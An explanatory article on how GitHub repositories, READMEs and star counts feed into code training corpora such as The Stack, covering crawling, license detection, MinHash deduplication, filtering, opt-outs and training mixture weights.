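# GitHub repositories and star counts in AI training data

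## What are a repository, a star and a code corpus?

GitHub is a website where programmers store, share and jointly develop software. Companies and research groups that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, copy code and the documents that explain it from GitHub and train their models on both. Almost anyone can publish code and documents there in a repository, which is a project folder, and any account can give a repository a star, which is a public bookmark. Can someone who controls a repository, and perhaps buys stars for it, influence what a model learns?

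Before a language model can learn from a repository's text, that text has to enter a code corpus, a large collection of source files and related text used to train language models. Stars matter only if the people who assemble the corpus use star counts to decide what to keep. Even if the text is included, the model still has to learn something from a few files among many millions.

### Repositories and READMEs

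A repository holds code, other files and each file's revision history, according to GitHub's documentation page *About repositories*. Its owner, a person or an organisation, can make it public, so that anyone on the internet can see it, or private, so that only chosen people can. A free account can have unlimited public repositories. Owners can publish without an editor's approval, as on a blogging site.

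A README is a text file that introduces a repository, and it is often the first thing a visitor sees. It is usually written in Markdown, a simple formatting language. GitHub's *About the repository README file* lists what a README typically covers: what the software does, why it is useful, how to get started, where to find help and who maintains it. In explaining why the software is useful, the owner is advocating for it. GitHub advises owners to limit the README to what newcomers need and to put longer documentation in a wiki.

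GitHub's annual activity report, *Octoverse* (2025), counted 630 million repositories and more than 180 million developers. The Japanese trade site @IT reported in *「Pythonを抜いた」 いま最も使用されている言語とは GitHubの年次調査「Octoverse 2025」* that about 395 million of the repositories, or 63%, were public. About 63% of the public repositories, or roughly 250 million, had a README.

GitHub's *Octoverse* (2026), published on 28 October, reports another record year of growth. The number of developers passed 225 million, according to @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは*. AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out coding tasks, wrote the first draft of more than 40% of pull requests (requests to merge changes into a repository) in September 2026, up from 17% in March. A growing share of the material that future corpora could draw on therefore originates with language models.

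### Stars, forks and downloads

Users star a repository by clicking a button at the top of its page, and they can remove the star by clicking again. GitHub's *Saving repositories with stars* gives two main reasons to star a repository: to find it again later and to show appreciation to its maintainer. Anyone can see which accounts have starred a public repository. The total number of stars, called the star count, also affects how easily people find a repository on GitHub, because many of the site's rankings depend on the count and the Explore page uses it to choose which popular repositories to show.

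A fork is a new repository that begins as a copy of an existing one, so that a developer can change the code without changing the original. A clone is a full copy of a repository downloaded to someone's own computer, including all past versions of its files. Unlike forking and cloning, starring does not copy the code. A person can star a repository without opening any of its files, and can use the software for years without starring it.

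Developers nonetheless treat the star count as the main sign of popularity. In a preliminary survey for *What's in a GitHub Star?*, Borges and Valente (2018) asked 400 randomly chosen users of Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, how useful three of GitHub's counts were for judging popularity. Only 54 people answered. Of these, 83% rated stars 3 or 4 out of 4, compared with 72% for forks and 67% for watchers, the users who ask for notifications about a repository.

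Borges and Valente (2018) measured how closely stars follow other signs of activity in the 5,000 repositories with the most stars in January 2017. They used rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relation. Stars and forks correlated at 0.56, stars and contributors at 0.50, and stars and commits (recorded changes to the files) at 0.44. Stars had almost no correlation with a repository's age (0.05). An earlier study of the top 2,500 repositories, *Understanding the Factors that Impact the Popularity of GitHub Repositories* (Borges, Hora and Valente, 2016), found almost the same correlation with forks, 0.55, but much weaker ones with contributors (0.34) and commits (0.25). The 2016 paper calls the correlation with forks strong, while the 2018 paper calls it moderate. Both studies cover only the most-starred repositories, so they can't show how stars relate to activity among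 ordinary repositories, where most of the text in a broad corpus would come from.

### Why people give stars

The main survey in the 2018 study asked people about a star they had recently given. For each of the 5,000 repositories, Borges and Valente looked up the most recent person to star it who had a public email address. They dropped 276 repositories whose last star was more than six months old, since the person might have forgotten the reason, and another 336 to avoid writing to the same person twice. In March 2017, they emailed 4,370 people to ask why they had starred the repository and whether they considered the number of stars before using or contributing to one. After 30 days, 791 had replied, a response rate of 18.8% excluding emails that bounced. Borges, the first author, then sorted the free-text answers into themes, sometimes placing one answer under several.

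Appreciation was the most common reason for starring a repository, given in 52.5% of the answers. Many respondents compared the star to the "like" button on a social network. Bookmarking came second at 51.1%, and 36.7% said they were using the software or had used it. A recommendation from a friend, a website or another developer was the reason in 4.6% of the answers. Five people could not say why they had starred the repository.

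The figure for use matters most for judging whether stars measure quality. Nearly two thirds of the respondents did not mention having used the software. Some had starred a repository because they had not tried it yet and wanted to find it again. An open question may well undercount use, since people who give one reason may leave out others, but it seems safe to say that a large share of genuine stars reflect interest in the software rather than experience with it.

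On the second question, 73% of the 777 people who answered said they consider the star count, and 23% said they do not. The rest gave unclear answers. Among those who consider it, about a quarter described its influence as high, while 29% called it one factor among others, such as recent activity, the license or the quality of the documentation. One respondent reported noticing only whether the count was in the hundreds, thousands or tens of thousands. The 73% is probably too high for developers in general, because everyone in the sample had recently starred a repository and chosen to answer a survey about it. The answers are also more than nine years old. Still, if even half of developers look at the count before they adopt software, a higher count can bring in users who then add more stars. That gives owners a commercial reason to want stars and helps explain fake stars, which people sell,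 trade or add from accounts they control to inflate a count.

Legitimate promotion raises star counts too. In a second survey, Borges and Valente asked 345 owners and leading contributors why their repositories had gained stars at the rate they did, and 115 replied. Of the 22 whose star counts had grown explosively, 16 credited posts on social media, mostly on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. Six mentioned the quality of the code or the documentation. A repository with the source code of the Apollo 11 guidance computer gained 19,270 stars in two weeks. A sudden jump in stars is therefore not always a sign of fraud, but Borges and Valente advise researchers to check whether a repository's stars arrived within a short period.

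### Star counts and quality

Stars are very unevenly spread. Within the top 5,000 of 2017 the median repository had 2,866, the lowest 1,596 and the highest 224,136. Outside that group most repositories have next to none. Dabic, Aghajani and Bavota (2021), in *Sampling Projects in GitHub for MSR Studies*, report from a preliminary analysis that fewer than 5% of repositories in the programming language Java have 10 or more stars. (MSR stands for mining software repositories, a field of research that analyses code and development histories in bulk.)

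Judging by their other numbers, the true share is probably well below 5%. They estimate that listing every public Java repository through GitHub's search service would take about 160,000 requests, at up to 100 results each, which implies some 16 million repositories. Their dataset, which includes only repositories with at least 10 stars, had 735,669 entries across ten programming languages. That total equals 4.6% of 16 million, and Java is only one of the ten languages, so the share must be a good deal smaller unless the dataset missed a great many repositories.

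Dabic and colleagues also warn that the number of stars is "not a good proxy" for a repository's quality or relevance. They credit the finding to Munaiah and colleagues, who built Reaper, a tool that looks for signs of sound engineering such as tests and documentation. According to Borges and Valente, that work found that selecting repositories by stars gave very high precision but low recall. Repositories with many stars were usually properly engineered, but the method missed a large part of the properly engineered software on GitHub. A high count is therefore fairly good evidence that a repository is serious, at least when the stars are genuine, but very little can be concluded from a low one.

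Dabic and colleagues themselves required 10 stars, mainly to save effort. The rule reduced the number of repositories they had to store and keep up to date, and they judged it a reasonable compromise between data quality and collection time. Anyone assembling a code corpus could use a star threshold for the same reason. Such a rule, which drops repositories with fewer than a set number of stars, takes one line of code to apply and removes a great deal of material. For Java, a threshold of 10 would discard more than 95% of repositories, including a lot of sound software that nobody had starred.

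Sorting by stars also affects which kinds of material rank highest. In the 2017 sample, 31% of repositories were written mainly in JavaScript, the language of interactive web pages, and 8.6% were tutorials, books and curated lists of links rather than software. These consist mostly of prose.

### How a code corpus becomes part of a model

Pretraining is the first and largest stage in training a language model. A program splits the training text into tokens, short pieces that may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The model receives a stretch of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually follows in the text more probable. It repeats this over often trillions of tokens. The procedure doesn't check whether a sentence is true, so it treats a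 README's claim that its library is the fastest of its kind the same way as the code beside it.

A code corpus such as The Stack, a public collection of source files from GitHub, is normally one source among several, alongside web pages, books and scientific papers. The developers choose a mixture weight for each source, meaning the share of the model's training text that comes from it. One full pass over a source is an epoch. If the mixture weight calls for more tokens than the source contains, the model goes through the source more than once:

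epochs = mixture weight × total training tokens ÷ tokens in the source

Suppose a model trains on 1,000 billion tokens with a mixture weight of 10% for code, and its code corpus contains 50 billion tokens. Training then uses 100 billion tokens of code, so the model goes through the corpus twice. A 500-token README in that corpus contributes 1,000 tokens, or one billionth of the training text.

Now suppose the developers apply a star threshold that cuts the corpus to 10 billion tokens, and leave the mixture weight at 10%. The model still trains on 100 billion tokens of code, but it now makes ten passes over a smaller corpus. The README contributes 5,000 tokens if it stays in the corpus, five times as many as before, and none if the threshold excludes it. The developers could avoid the extra repetition by lowering the mixture weight to 2%. The model would then train on the README twice, as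 before, if it stayed in the corpus.

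## How does a repository get into The Stack?

Suppose a student publishes a small Python library for weather data on GitHub. Her repository contains a README, six Python files, a logo, a 12 MB table of temperature readings and a folder of map-drawing code she copied from another project. She has not added a license, and the repository has no stars. Her README and most of her code could still end up in the third version of The Stack, which the AI company Hugging Face released for free in 2026.

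Companies that sell language models seldom disclose their training data, so outsiders can't trace a repository through most corpora. The Stack is an exception because Hugging Face describes each step in a dataset card, the page that documents a published dataset. Some of the card's example rows are repositories much like the student's, including a navigation-bar exercise with five commits and a music survey with eight, both with zero stars.

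### The crawl list and the snapshot

A crawler, a program that downloads files automatically, needs a list of addresses to visit. Hugging Face made its list by combining two existing records. One was GH Archive, an open project that logs public activity on GitHub, such as uploading changes, forking a repository or commenting on an issue. The other was the records, as of 18 May 2025, of Software Heritage, a non-profit organisation that tries to preserve all source code. Every GitHub repository in either record went on the list. One logged event is enough to include the student's repository, and her own upload would normally produce it.

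For each repository, the crawler recorded the number of stars and forks, then downloaded a single snapshot of the default branch at its latest commit. A branch is a parallel version of a project's files, and the default branch is the one that visitors see first. The crawler did not collect the revision history. The snapshot would leave out a sentence that the student had deleted from her README the day before, as well as anything she kept only on another branch. The crawl ended on 7 August 2025, so v3 contains nothing written after that date, even if the repository has since become popular. The dataset records the commit for every repository, so anyone can look up the exact version that the crawler copied.

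The crawler left out files larger than 5 MB and binary files, which hold data such as images rather than text. It took at most a million files from any repository and skipped forks with fewer than five stars. The student's repository is not a fork, but the crawler leaves out its logo and temperature table.

Hugging Face's page for the full corpus, *The Stack v3*, lists 43.9 billion files in 224 million repositories. The crawl did not capture the contents of 13.5 billion of those files because they were binary, too large or not regular files. The corpus also leaves out the contents of another 14.8 billion because the team's software could not identify their language or format. In all, the corpus lists 64% of the files without their contents.

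The crawl also missed a good part of the about 395 million repositories that were public in 2025. The rule on forks probably explains some of the gap, and owners also delete repositories or make them private. In *The Stack*, the paper on the first version, Kocetkov, Li and colleagues (2022) report downloading 137.36 million repositories from a list of 220.92 million names.

### Which license covers a file?

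A software license states what other people may do with the code. A permissive license, such as MIT or Apache 2.0, allows reuse with few conditions. A copyleft license, such as the GPL, requires anyone who distributes a modified version to do so under the same terms. Without a license, the public has no right to reuse the code.

A repository's license can be hard to determine. Owners can set a license for the whole repository on GitHub's website, but most do not. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (Lozhkov, Li et al., 2024), the paper on the dataset's second version, reports that 96.93% of repositories had no such setting on record. Many of these may still have had a license, since owners often put the text in a file instead. The team therefore searched the repositories' files for licenses, and v3 uses the same method.

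The search begins with file names. The software picks out every file whose name suggests legal text, such as LICENSE, COPYING or NOTICE, and it also picks out README files, because authors often mention the license there. A program called ScanCode then looks for license wording inside these files. When it finds some, the label spreads to every file in the same folder and in all the folders below it. A file covered by license texts in several folders receives all their labels. Hugging Face then sorts the files as follows:

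| What ScanCode finds for a file | Label | Included in v3? |
|---|---|---|
| A permissive license and no conflicting one | permissive | Yes |
| No license | no license | Yes |
| A non-permissive license, alone or alongside a permissive one | non-permissive | No |

Suppose the student adds a line to her README that puts the project under the MIT license. The README is in the top folder, so the MIT label applies to the whole repository. But the folder of map-drawing code contains its own copy of the GPL. Files in that folder therefore have both labels, and v3 leaves them out but keeps everything else. If she had put the MIT line in a README inside a documentation folder, it would have covered only that folder, and her Python files would have had no detected license.

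The repository she actually published has no license line. The map-drawing code is still excluded because of the GPL, while the README and the six Python files stay in as files with no license. If she had declared the whole project to be under the GPL, all of it would have been excluded, including the README. A single sentence in a README can therefore decide whether a repository enters the corpus. The labels can also be wrong. ScanCode might label a whole repository as GPL because its README mentions another program's GPL license, and the team warns that its license information is only as accurate as ScanCode and GitHub's own data.

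Oddly, the rule excludes code whose author allowed reuse on certain terms by publishing under the GPL, but includes code whose author gave no permission at all. Lozhkov and colleagues explain that they excluded copyleft code because they were unsure how its authors felt about AI training and because there was relatively little of it. *Fresh Data for Coding Models*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, points out that the public has no right to reuse the files without a license. One developer objected on these grounds in *Legal issue(s)*, a post on the dataset's discussion page. He had put no open-source license on his website's code and reserved all rights to it, but found it in The Stack anyway. Hugging Face replied with a link to the form for removal requests.

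### Is The Stack permissively licensed?

The Stack v1 contained only permissively licensed code, apart from detection errors and three mild copyleft licenses that the team first took for permissive ones and later removed. Kocetkov and colleagues found no license in 82% of the repositories they downloaded, and keeping only permissively licensed files cut the data for the 30 programming languages they analysed from 29.6 TB to 3.1 TB. Lozhkov and colleagues also included files with no detected license in v2, and v3 does the same, so the common description of The Stack as permissively licensed code fits only v1.

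Some descriptions of The Stack still reflect v1's license rule, even though v2 changed it. The first two versions came from BigCode, a research collaboration led by Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow. BigCode's page on StarCoder2, the family of models trained on v2, still describes The Stack as a dataset of permissively licensed code. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) praises v1 for using only permissive licenses and then describes v2 as larger and more diverse, without mentioning the rule change.

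The Stack v3 excludes files whose detected license is non-permissive, but keeps files with no detected license. In v1's crawl, repositories with no detected license outnumbered permissively licensed ones by about six to one. If the 2025 crawl was similar, most repositories in v3 have no detected license, although ScanCode may find some licenses that v1's detector missed.

The extra code improved results in one experiment. Kocetkov and colleagues trained small models on Python files and tested them on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. With near-duplicates and leaked test problems removed from the training data, the model trained on files regardless of license solved 45.5% of the problems within 100 attempts each, compared with 36.0% for the model trained only on permissively licensed files. The larger set included both copyleft and unlicensed code, so the experiment doesn't show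 how much the unlicensed files alone contributed.

### How does the corpus find near-duplicates?

Programmers copy one another's files so often that only 5.28 billion of the 51.76 billion files in the repositories downloaded for v1 were distinct. The software finds exact copies easily by computing a fingerprint from each file's contents, and it stores only one file per fingerprint. But changing a single comma produces a new fingerprint, so this method misses near-duplicates, which are files whose text overlaps so much that a corpus keeps only one of them.

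To find these, Hugging Face compared files by their 5-grams, which are runs of five consecutive words or symbols. Suppose the student's README contains this sentence of 24 words:

> This small library reads hourly temperature data from public weather stations, removes duplicate rows and saves the result as one table for each city.

The first 5-gram is "This small library reads hourly" and the next is "small library reads hourly temperature". There are 20 in all, ending with "one table for each city". Now suppose that another repository contains the same sentence with "region" in place of "city". Only the last 5-gram differs. The two versions share 19 5-grams and each has one of its own, which makes 21 distinct ones. Their Jaccard similarity is the number of shared items divided by the number of distinct items:

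Jaccard similarity = 19 ÷ 21 ≈ 0.90

The cut-off in v3 is 0.7, so the two versions count as near-duplicates. If the change had instead been from "removes" to "drops", five 5-grams would differ, because a word in the middle of a sentence belongs to five of them. The versions would then share 15 of 25 distinct 5-grams, giving a similarity of 0.60, and would count as different texts. One changed word matters this much only because the text is so short. In a 500-word README, the same change would leave the similarity at 0.98.

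Comparing every pair of files in this way would take far too long. As Sabr Research's *Deduplication at Scale* explains, the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of files, so a billion files make about 500 quadrillion pairs. The usual remedy is MinHash, which estimates Jaccard similarity from a short summary of each file. According to the Made of Bugs blog post *Finding near-duplicates with Jaccard similarity and MinHash*, the developers of the language model GPT-3 also used it.

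MinHash assigns every 5-gram an effectively random number and records only the smallest number in each file. The recorded numbers for two files match exactly when the 5-gram with the smallest number across both files appears in both. Every distinct 5-gram in the two files is equally likely to have that number, so the chance of a match equals the share of distinct 5-grams that the files have in common, which is their Jaccard similarity.

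The software repeats this 256 times with different numbers and uses the share of matches as its estimate. About 232 of the 256 should match for the versions with "city" and "region", and about 154 for those with "removes" and "drops". Near the cut-off of 0.7, chance moves the estimate by about 0.03 either way, so some pairs will land on the wrong side. To avoid comparing every pair, the software uses an index to group files whose summaries partly agree, and checks only pairs within the same group.

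Matching files then form clusters. If file A matches file B and B matches file C, all three can share a cluster even if A and C overlap by less than 0.7. The training set includes only one file per cluster, normally the one from the repository with the most stars. The student wrote her README herself and no other file resembles it, so it stays. If she had copied one of her Python files from a popular tutorial, her copy would probably be removed.

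Removing near-duplicates improves models trained on the data. Kocetkov and colleagues trained one model on all the permissively licensed Python files and another on the same files without near-duplicates. The first model solved 27.2% of HumanEval problems within 100 attempts, and the second solved 37.0%. Across all languages, near-duplicates made up 38.6% of the permissively licensed files and more than half of their volume.

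### Quality filters and personal data

The next filters are based mainly on a file's form. Hugging Face drops files in which fewer than a quarter of the characters are letters, files with more than 100,000 lines and files with very long lines, though Markdown and some other text formats are exempt from the line-length limit. It also drops files that contain large blocks of encoded data or are marked in their opening lines as program-generated. It keeps a web page only if visible text totals at least 100 characters and makes up at least 20% of the file. These rules remove a lot of machine-made clutter, but they don't test whether code works. Like pretraining, they also don't check whether a README's claims are true.

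For v2, the team also scanned for malicious software and removed 59,442 files, or 0.009% of the total. Hugging Face warns that v3 may still contain malicious code.

StarPII, a model that detects personal information, then searches the remaining files for names, email addresses, passwords, access keys and IP addresses. The software replaces each one it finds with a placeholder. The student's contact address would disappear from her README, but the text around it would stay. This replacement applies only to the training set. The full corpus, which Hugging Face also publishes for people who want to apply their own filters, contains the files as the crawler found them.

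Finally, the software groups the surviving files by repository, so that a model can train on the student's README and her Python code together. Lozhkov and colleagues grouped files this way to train StarCoder2. They put each repository's files in random order and, half of the time, placed the repository's name and the file paths before the text, so a repository's name can also become training text.

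### How large is the training set?

The finished training set contains files from 173 million repositories, or 77% of the 224 million that the crawler copied. It has 15.9 TB of text in 713 programming and markup languages. That is about 4.9 trillion tokens, an average of roughly 28,000 per repository. If the student's README is 500 tokens long, it makes up about one ten-billionth of the total.

Hugging Face reports that removing near-duplicates reduced the corpus from 113.7 TB to 99.3 TB, so the quality filters and the limits on some file types account for most of the fall to 15.9 TB. The team caps the largest formats, including HTML, at a fixed amount of data each. In v2, HTML similarly shrank from about 2,420 GB to 99 GB between deduplication and training.

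### Can a developer opt out?

Developers can check whether The Stack contains their code with an online tool called "Am I in The Stack?" and ask for its removal. Hugging Face removes the repositories before the next update. The student would have to know that the corpus exists, and she could ask only after the crawler had copied her work. Removing her repository from a new release doesn't delete it from copies people have already downloaded, or undo the training of existing models. To limit the problem, BigCode's *Datasets* requires people who download The Stack to agree to use the latest permitted version. It also sets out a plan to update the data every three months.

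Very few developers have opted out. Before training StarCoder2, Lozhkov and colleagues announced the plan on the social network X and accepted opt-out requests until 20 November 2023. They removed 1,561 repositories belonging to 91 users and organisations, about 0.003% of the files. People disagree about how promptly the team handles requests. AverseABFun complained in *Legal issue(s)* that somebody's request had gone unanswered for more than a year.

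Contributors to a shared project have even less control, because only the repository's owner can ask for it to be removed. In July 2026 a contributor to NixOS, an open-source operating system, asked the organisation behind it to withdraw its repositories from The Stack. The forum thread, *Opt out of HuggingFace's "The Stack"*, turned into a dispute about the MIT license. Another participant argued that the license plainly permits this kind of use. The contributor replied that it also requires copies to carry a copyright notice, which gets lost in training. A third participant was glad to have his code in the corpus, because he expected models trained on it to become better at Nix, the project's programming language.

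### How did earlier versions differ?

The student's repository would have been excluded from v1 because it has no license. It could have been included in v2 if Software Heritage had archived it by September 2023.

| | v1 (2022) | v2 (2024) | v3 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the files | GitHub | Software Heritage's archive | GitHub |
| Date of the copies | November 2021 to June 2022 | archive as of 6 September 2023 | crawl completed 7 August 2025 |
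| Files with no detected license | Excluded | Included | Included |
| Cut-off for near-duplicates | 0.85 | 0.7, within each language | 0.7, across all languages |
| Full corpus | 6.4 TB | 67.5 TB | 113.7 TB |
| Training set | about 200 billion tokens | about 550 billion tokens | about 4.9 trillion tokens |

The sizes and token counts come from Hugging Face's card for v3. By those figures, v3's training set is about nine times as large as v2's. Lozhkov and colleagues counted 775 billion tokens of source code in the version of v2 that included every language, so by their count v3's training set is only about six times as large.

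The Stack v2 was also harder to use than v3, which includes the files' text in the download. V2 listed identifiers for the files rather than their contents, and under the terms in Hugging Face's *The Stack v2*, bulk downloads required an agreement with Software Heritage and INRIA, a French research institute.

*Fresh Data for Coding Models* reports that the team building v3 found a bug in v2's deduplication, which had discarded more files than intended. Deduplication shrank the corpus by 52% in v2, from 67.5 TB to 32.1 TB, compared with 13% in v3. The bug may explain part of that difference, but v3 also checks the estimated similarity of each proposed match, which prevents some wrongful removals. A file's absence from v2 is therefore weak evidence that the corpus held a better or more popular copy.

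## How much prose comes in with the code?

Much of the text in a code corpus is prose. The student's README is one example, and larger projects add manuals, tutorials and comments in the code. Some corpora also include developers' discussions of each project from GitHub. Owners make most of their claims about their software in prose, so the amount of prose affects what a model could learn from those claims.

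*StarCoder* (Li, Ben Allal and colleagues, 2023) describes a coding model trained on The Stack v1 and gives an unusually detailed breakdown of the training data, listing the volume of every format.

### What went into StarCoder

Markdown, the format of most READMEs, made up 74.93 GB, or 9.8%, of the training data. Java was the only programming language that made up more, and no programming language had as many files as Markdown's 21 million. These files include tutorials, change logs and documentation pages as well as READMEs, and the table does not list them separately. The average Markdown file was about 3.6 KB, or roughly 500 to 600 words of English.

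| Source | Volume in training | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Markdown | 74.93 GB | 9.8% |
| Issues and pull requests | 54.40 GB | 7.1% |
| TeX, a format for scientific papers | 5.20 GB | 0.7% |
| reStructuredText | 3.32 GB | 0.4% |
| *For comparison:* Java | 86.94 GB | 11.3% |
| *For comparison:* Python | 60.40 GB | 7.9% |

Markdown, reStructuredText and GitHub issues together come to about 133 GB, or 17% of the training data, more than twice Python's share. ReStructuredText is an alternative to Markdown that many Python projects use for their manuals, and issues are discussion threads where people report bugs or request features. Not all of this text is prose, since READMEs contain code examples and bug reports contain error logs, but the 17% also leaves out all the comments inside code files.

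The shares in the table imply a total of about 767 GB, but Li and colleagues report 799 GB. Their total apparently counts all 64 GB of commits, although they weighted the commits as 32 GB, which would explain the 32 GB difference. Dividing by the reported total would lower Markdown's share only to 9.4%.

Markdown ranks so high partly because the quality filters remove very little of it. According to the table, the source files came to about 1,280 GB after near-duplicates were removed, and 6% of that was Markdown. The filters then cut JavaScript by more than half, HTML by 80% and JSON, a format for storing data, by 98%. Markdown lost only 0.4% of its volume, so its share of the source files rose to 11%. Adding issues, commits and notebooks then brought its final share down to 9.8%.

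Li and colleagues asked 18 members of the project's community to inspect samples of each file type and check that they looked like normal code written by people, rather than text, data or a single long line of program output. The team dropped 36 file extensions after this inspection but kept Markdown.

### Issues, notebooks and comments

The team filtered issues much more strictly than Markdown. They deleted issues with very short messages, cut the middle out of long comments and removed comments by bots. They treated the number of participants as a sign of quality, so they kept threads with only one participant only if they were fairly short. They also removed threads in languages other than English and replaced usernames with numbers. They did not search the issues for near-duplicates because they thought these were unlikely.

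READMEs don't have to pass a test of this kind. An issue with one participant might be excluded for being too long, but a README with one author can be almost any length. This is reasonable because one person or a small team normally writes a README, but it also means that the second-largest format in StarCoder's training data consists mainly of text that project owners wrote about their own work.

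Some prose comes paired with code in Jupyter notebooks, which are documents that mix short programs with explanations and results. Li and colleagues split each Python notebook into blocks of text, each followed by the code it introduces, because each pair resembles an instruction and its answer. These notebooks supplied 6 GB, or 0.8% of the training data. Another 7 GB came from notebooks they had converted into ordinary scripts.

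Comments are harder to measure, because StarCoder's table counts them as part of the code around them. Kocetkov and colleagues list 41 natural languages in the comments and docstrings (descriptions at the start of a function or file) of The Stack v1, including English, Chinese and Latin. They consider this text essential for training models to write documentation and to turn plain-language requests into code. A corpus without any prose would therefore be a poor choice for training a coding assistant.

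READMEs are multilingual too. In June 2026, GitHub released a dataset that labels the language of READMEs, issues and pull requests in more than 40 million repositories. According to Help Net Security's *GitHub releases an open dataset for multilingual developer content* (2026), Portuguese is the most common language after English in READMEs and appears in over 3 million repositories. Korean is the most common non-English language in issues but ranks only fifth in READMEs. The labels are rough because GitHub's software examined only the first 150 characters of each text, and READMEs often begin with badges or commands. Still, the READMEs in StarCoder's training data were probably in a wider mix of languages than the issues, since Li and colleagues describe no language filter for Markdown.

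### Does The Stack v3 contain READMEs?

*Fresh Data for Coding Models* describes The Stack v3 as source code and notebooks only, with no issues, pull requests or documentation. The dataset card suggests that the exclusion is narrower than this implies, and that Hugging Face may not remove the READMEs.

According to the card's note on scope, v3 does not include the "additional non-code sources" used to train StarCoder2. Hugging Face lists documentation among these sources, alongside issues, Wikipedia and scientific papers. This refers to the separate collection of documentation that Lozhkov and colleagues added to StarCoder2's training data, so the note doesn't exclude documentation stored in a repository as ordinary files.

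Other parts of the card make it nearly certain that such files are present. Markdown's exemption from the line-length limit would be pointless if the training set had no Markdown. The card also shows the start of the file list for ten sample repositories from the training set. Two of the lists begin with a file that looks just like a README, with the project's name in a Markdown heading followed by a short description. One calls its project a website, and the other starts with "Elementary level". The sample cuts off the file names, but these files are very likely READMEs.

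The Stack v3 therefore does contain READMEs. The card doesn't give their volume, but they would come to roughly 390 GB, or 2.4% of the training set, which is about 120 billion tokens. This estimate assumes that 63% of the 173 million repositories in the training set have a README, the same proportion as among public repositories in 2025, and that each README is as long as StarCoder's average Markdown file. The true figure could be lower, because many READMEs are near-duplicates based on a template. The estimate excludes other Markdown files.

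Newer corpora also keep documentation in their broadest collections. Tu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *UltraData-Code*, sorted files from about 85 million GitHub repositories by format so that they could clean each format, including documentation, with its own set of rules.

Some developers search for extra prose. In *OpenCoder*, Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, to recognise text related to programming. They ran it over text files from GitHub and recovered 178 GB, more than twice the volume of all the Markdown in StarCoder. Because this method selects texts that are about code, a README that explains a software library would be a natural candidate.

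### Does repository text get extra weight?

People sometimes assume that developers give text from GitHub extra weight because it comes from experts. The way to check is to compare a source's share of the training mixture with its share of the collected text:

relative weight = share of the mixture ÷ share of the collected text

A result above 1 means the model is trained on the source more often than its size alone would imply, and a result below 1 means less often.

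The Pile (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2020) is an early public collection of training text from many sources. GitHub supplied 95.16 of its 825.18 GiB, or 11.5%, but its mixture weight was only 7.59%, about 0.66 times its share by size. The weight is lower because one pass over The Pile includes the GitHub text once but some other sources, including Wikipedia, up to three times. These repeats increase the effective size of the collection to about 1,254 GiB and so reduce GitHub's share.

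StarCoder's developers considered giving some programming languages more weight but decided against it. Li and colleagues argue that the most plentiful languages are also the most popular, so more users benefit when a model learns them well. They sampled most sources in proportion to their volume, and the main exceptions were all reductions. They cut the data formats JSON and YAML to 1 GB each and CSS, which controls the appearance of web pages, to 3 GB, because they did not want to use training to memorise data. These cuts, together with the halved weight of commits, raised Markdown from 9.2% of the collected text to 9.8% of the mixture, a relative weight of 1.06.

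StarCoderBase, the first model in the family, nevertheless trained on each README several times. It trained on a trillion tokens, and Hugging Face puts the training set of The Stack v1 at about 200 billion. That implies five passes, or a little over four if the count leaves out issues and commits. A 500-token README would have contributed 2,000 to 2,500 tokens, at most 2.5 billionths of the training text. Most of the code was repeated just as often, so repetition didn't give the README more weight relative to the files next to it.

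Neither case suggests that repository text in general gets special treatment, but both are several years old, and a data mixture can change during training.

### What changes late in training?

Developers often finish training with a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset, a stage some call mid-training. This stage can considerably change the balance between code and prose.

StarCoder is an early example. After training StarCoderBase on the trillion tokens of mixed data, Li and colleagues trained it on another 35 billion tokens of Python to produce the final model. This stage used only code, so it included comments and docstrings in the Python files but not READMEs in Markdown.

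Tu and colleagues select much more narrowly. From their broad collection, they keep only files in 11 programming languages that contain algorithms or other problem-solving logic. About 12% of the files in those languages pass, leaving about 400 billion tokens. When the team applied the same selection to The Stack v3, about 240 billion of its 4.9 trillion tokens remained, or 5%. A README would almost never pass such a selection, and the team also excludes source files that contain only comments.

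Tu and colleagues tested the selection by taking a small model already trained on 1.3 trillion tokens and training it on another 100 billion tokens of code. On the first attempt, the model solved an average of 27.0% of the problems in EvalPlus, a set of Python tests, after training on the broad collection, and 47.0% after training on the selected files. This does not show that READMEs are harmful, because neither version of the model received Markdown files in this stage. The team had limited the broad collection to the same 11 programming languages to make the comparison fair.

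Tu and colleagues then used a language model to turn selected code files into exercises, each with a task in plain language, an explanation, a solution and tests. When these exercises replaced half of the selected code, the EvalPlus average rose to 57.1%. The main version used only the tasks and solutions. In a shorter run of 10 billion tokens, adding the explanations and tests lowered the average from 39.8% to 37.5%, probably because they left less room for tasks and solutions. The prose that helped in this stage was a clear problem statement that the model wrote for a particular piece of code, and it had little in common with an owner's description of a project.

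The runs also needed little repetition. A run of 100 billion tokens uses about a quarter of the 400 billion available in the selected files, so each file would appear less than once on average.

Late training sometimes includes GitHub's prose. *OctoLong* (2026), a paper on mid-training models to handle long texts, lists 2.29 million samples of issues and pull-request discussions in its data, compared with 2.83 million samples of algorithmic code from OpenCoder and 61,111 samples from The Stack v2. These counts don't measure each source's share of the training text, because a single sample from The Stack v2 can contain much of a repository.

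In recent mixtures, code can make up all of a late training stage, which gives the chosen files a high relative weight, but in the examples here that extra weight goes to algorithms, exercises and discussions. Companies that keep their training data secret seldom publish mixture weights, so the weight of READMEs in the most widely used models is unknown.

### Copies outside GitHub

A README can reach a model by other routes. Many programmers publish finished libraries on package registries, websites where others can find and download them. A registry often displays the README on the library's page. Index sites, which help people search for software, copy READMEs as well. Web crawls, which supply much of the text for general language models, can pick up any of these pages. Lozhkov and colleagues went directly to package registries when they collected documentation for StarCoder2.

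TruffleHog is a program that searches code for leaked passwords and keys. Its page on the registry for the Go programming language reproduces questions and answers from the project's README. Ecosyste.ms' *TruffleHog*, a page on an index of open-source software, also displays README text and gives the license as the GNU AGPLv3, a copyleft license. The Stack's license rule should therefore exclude the repository, including its README. But web crawlers can still reach the copies on the other two sites, so a model trained on both web pages and The Stack could learn the text anyway.

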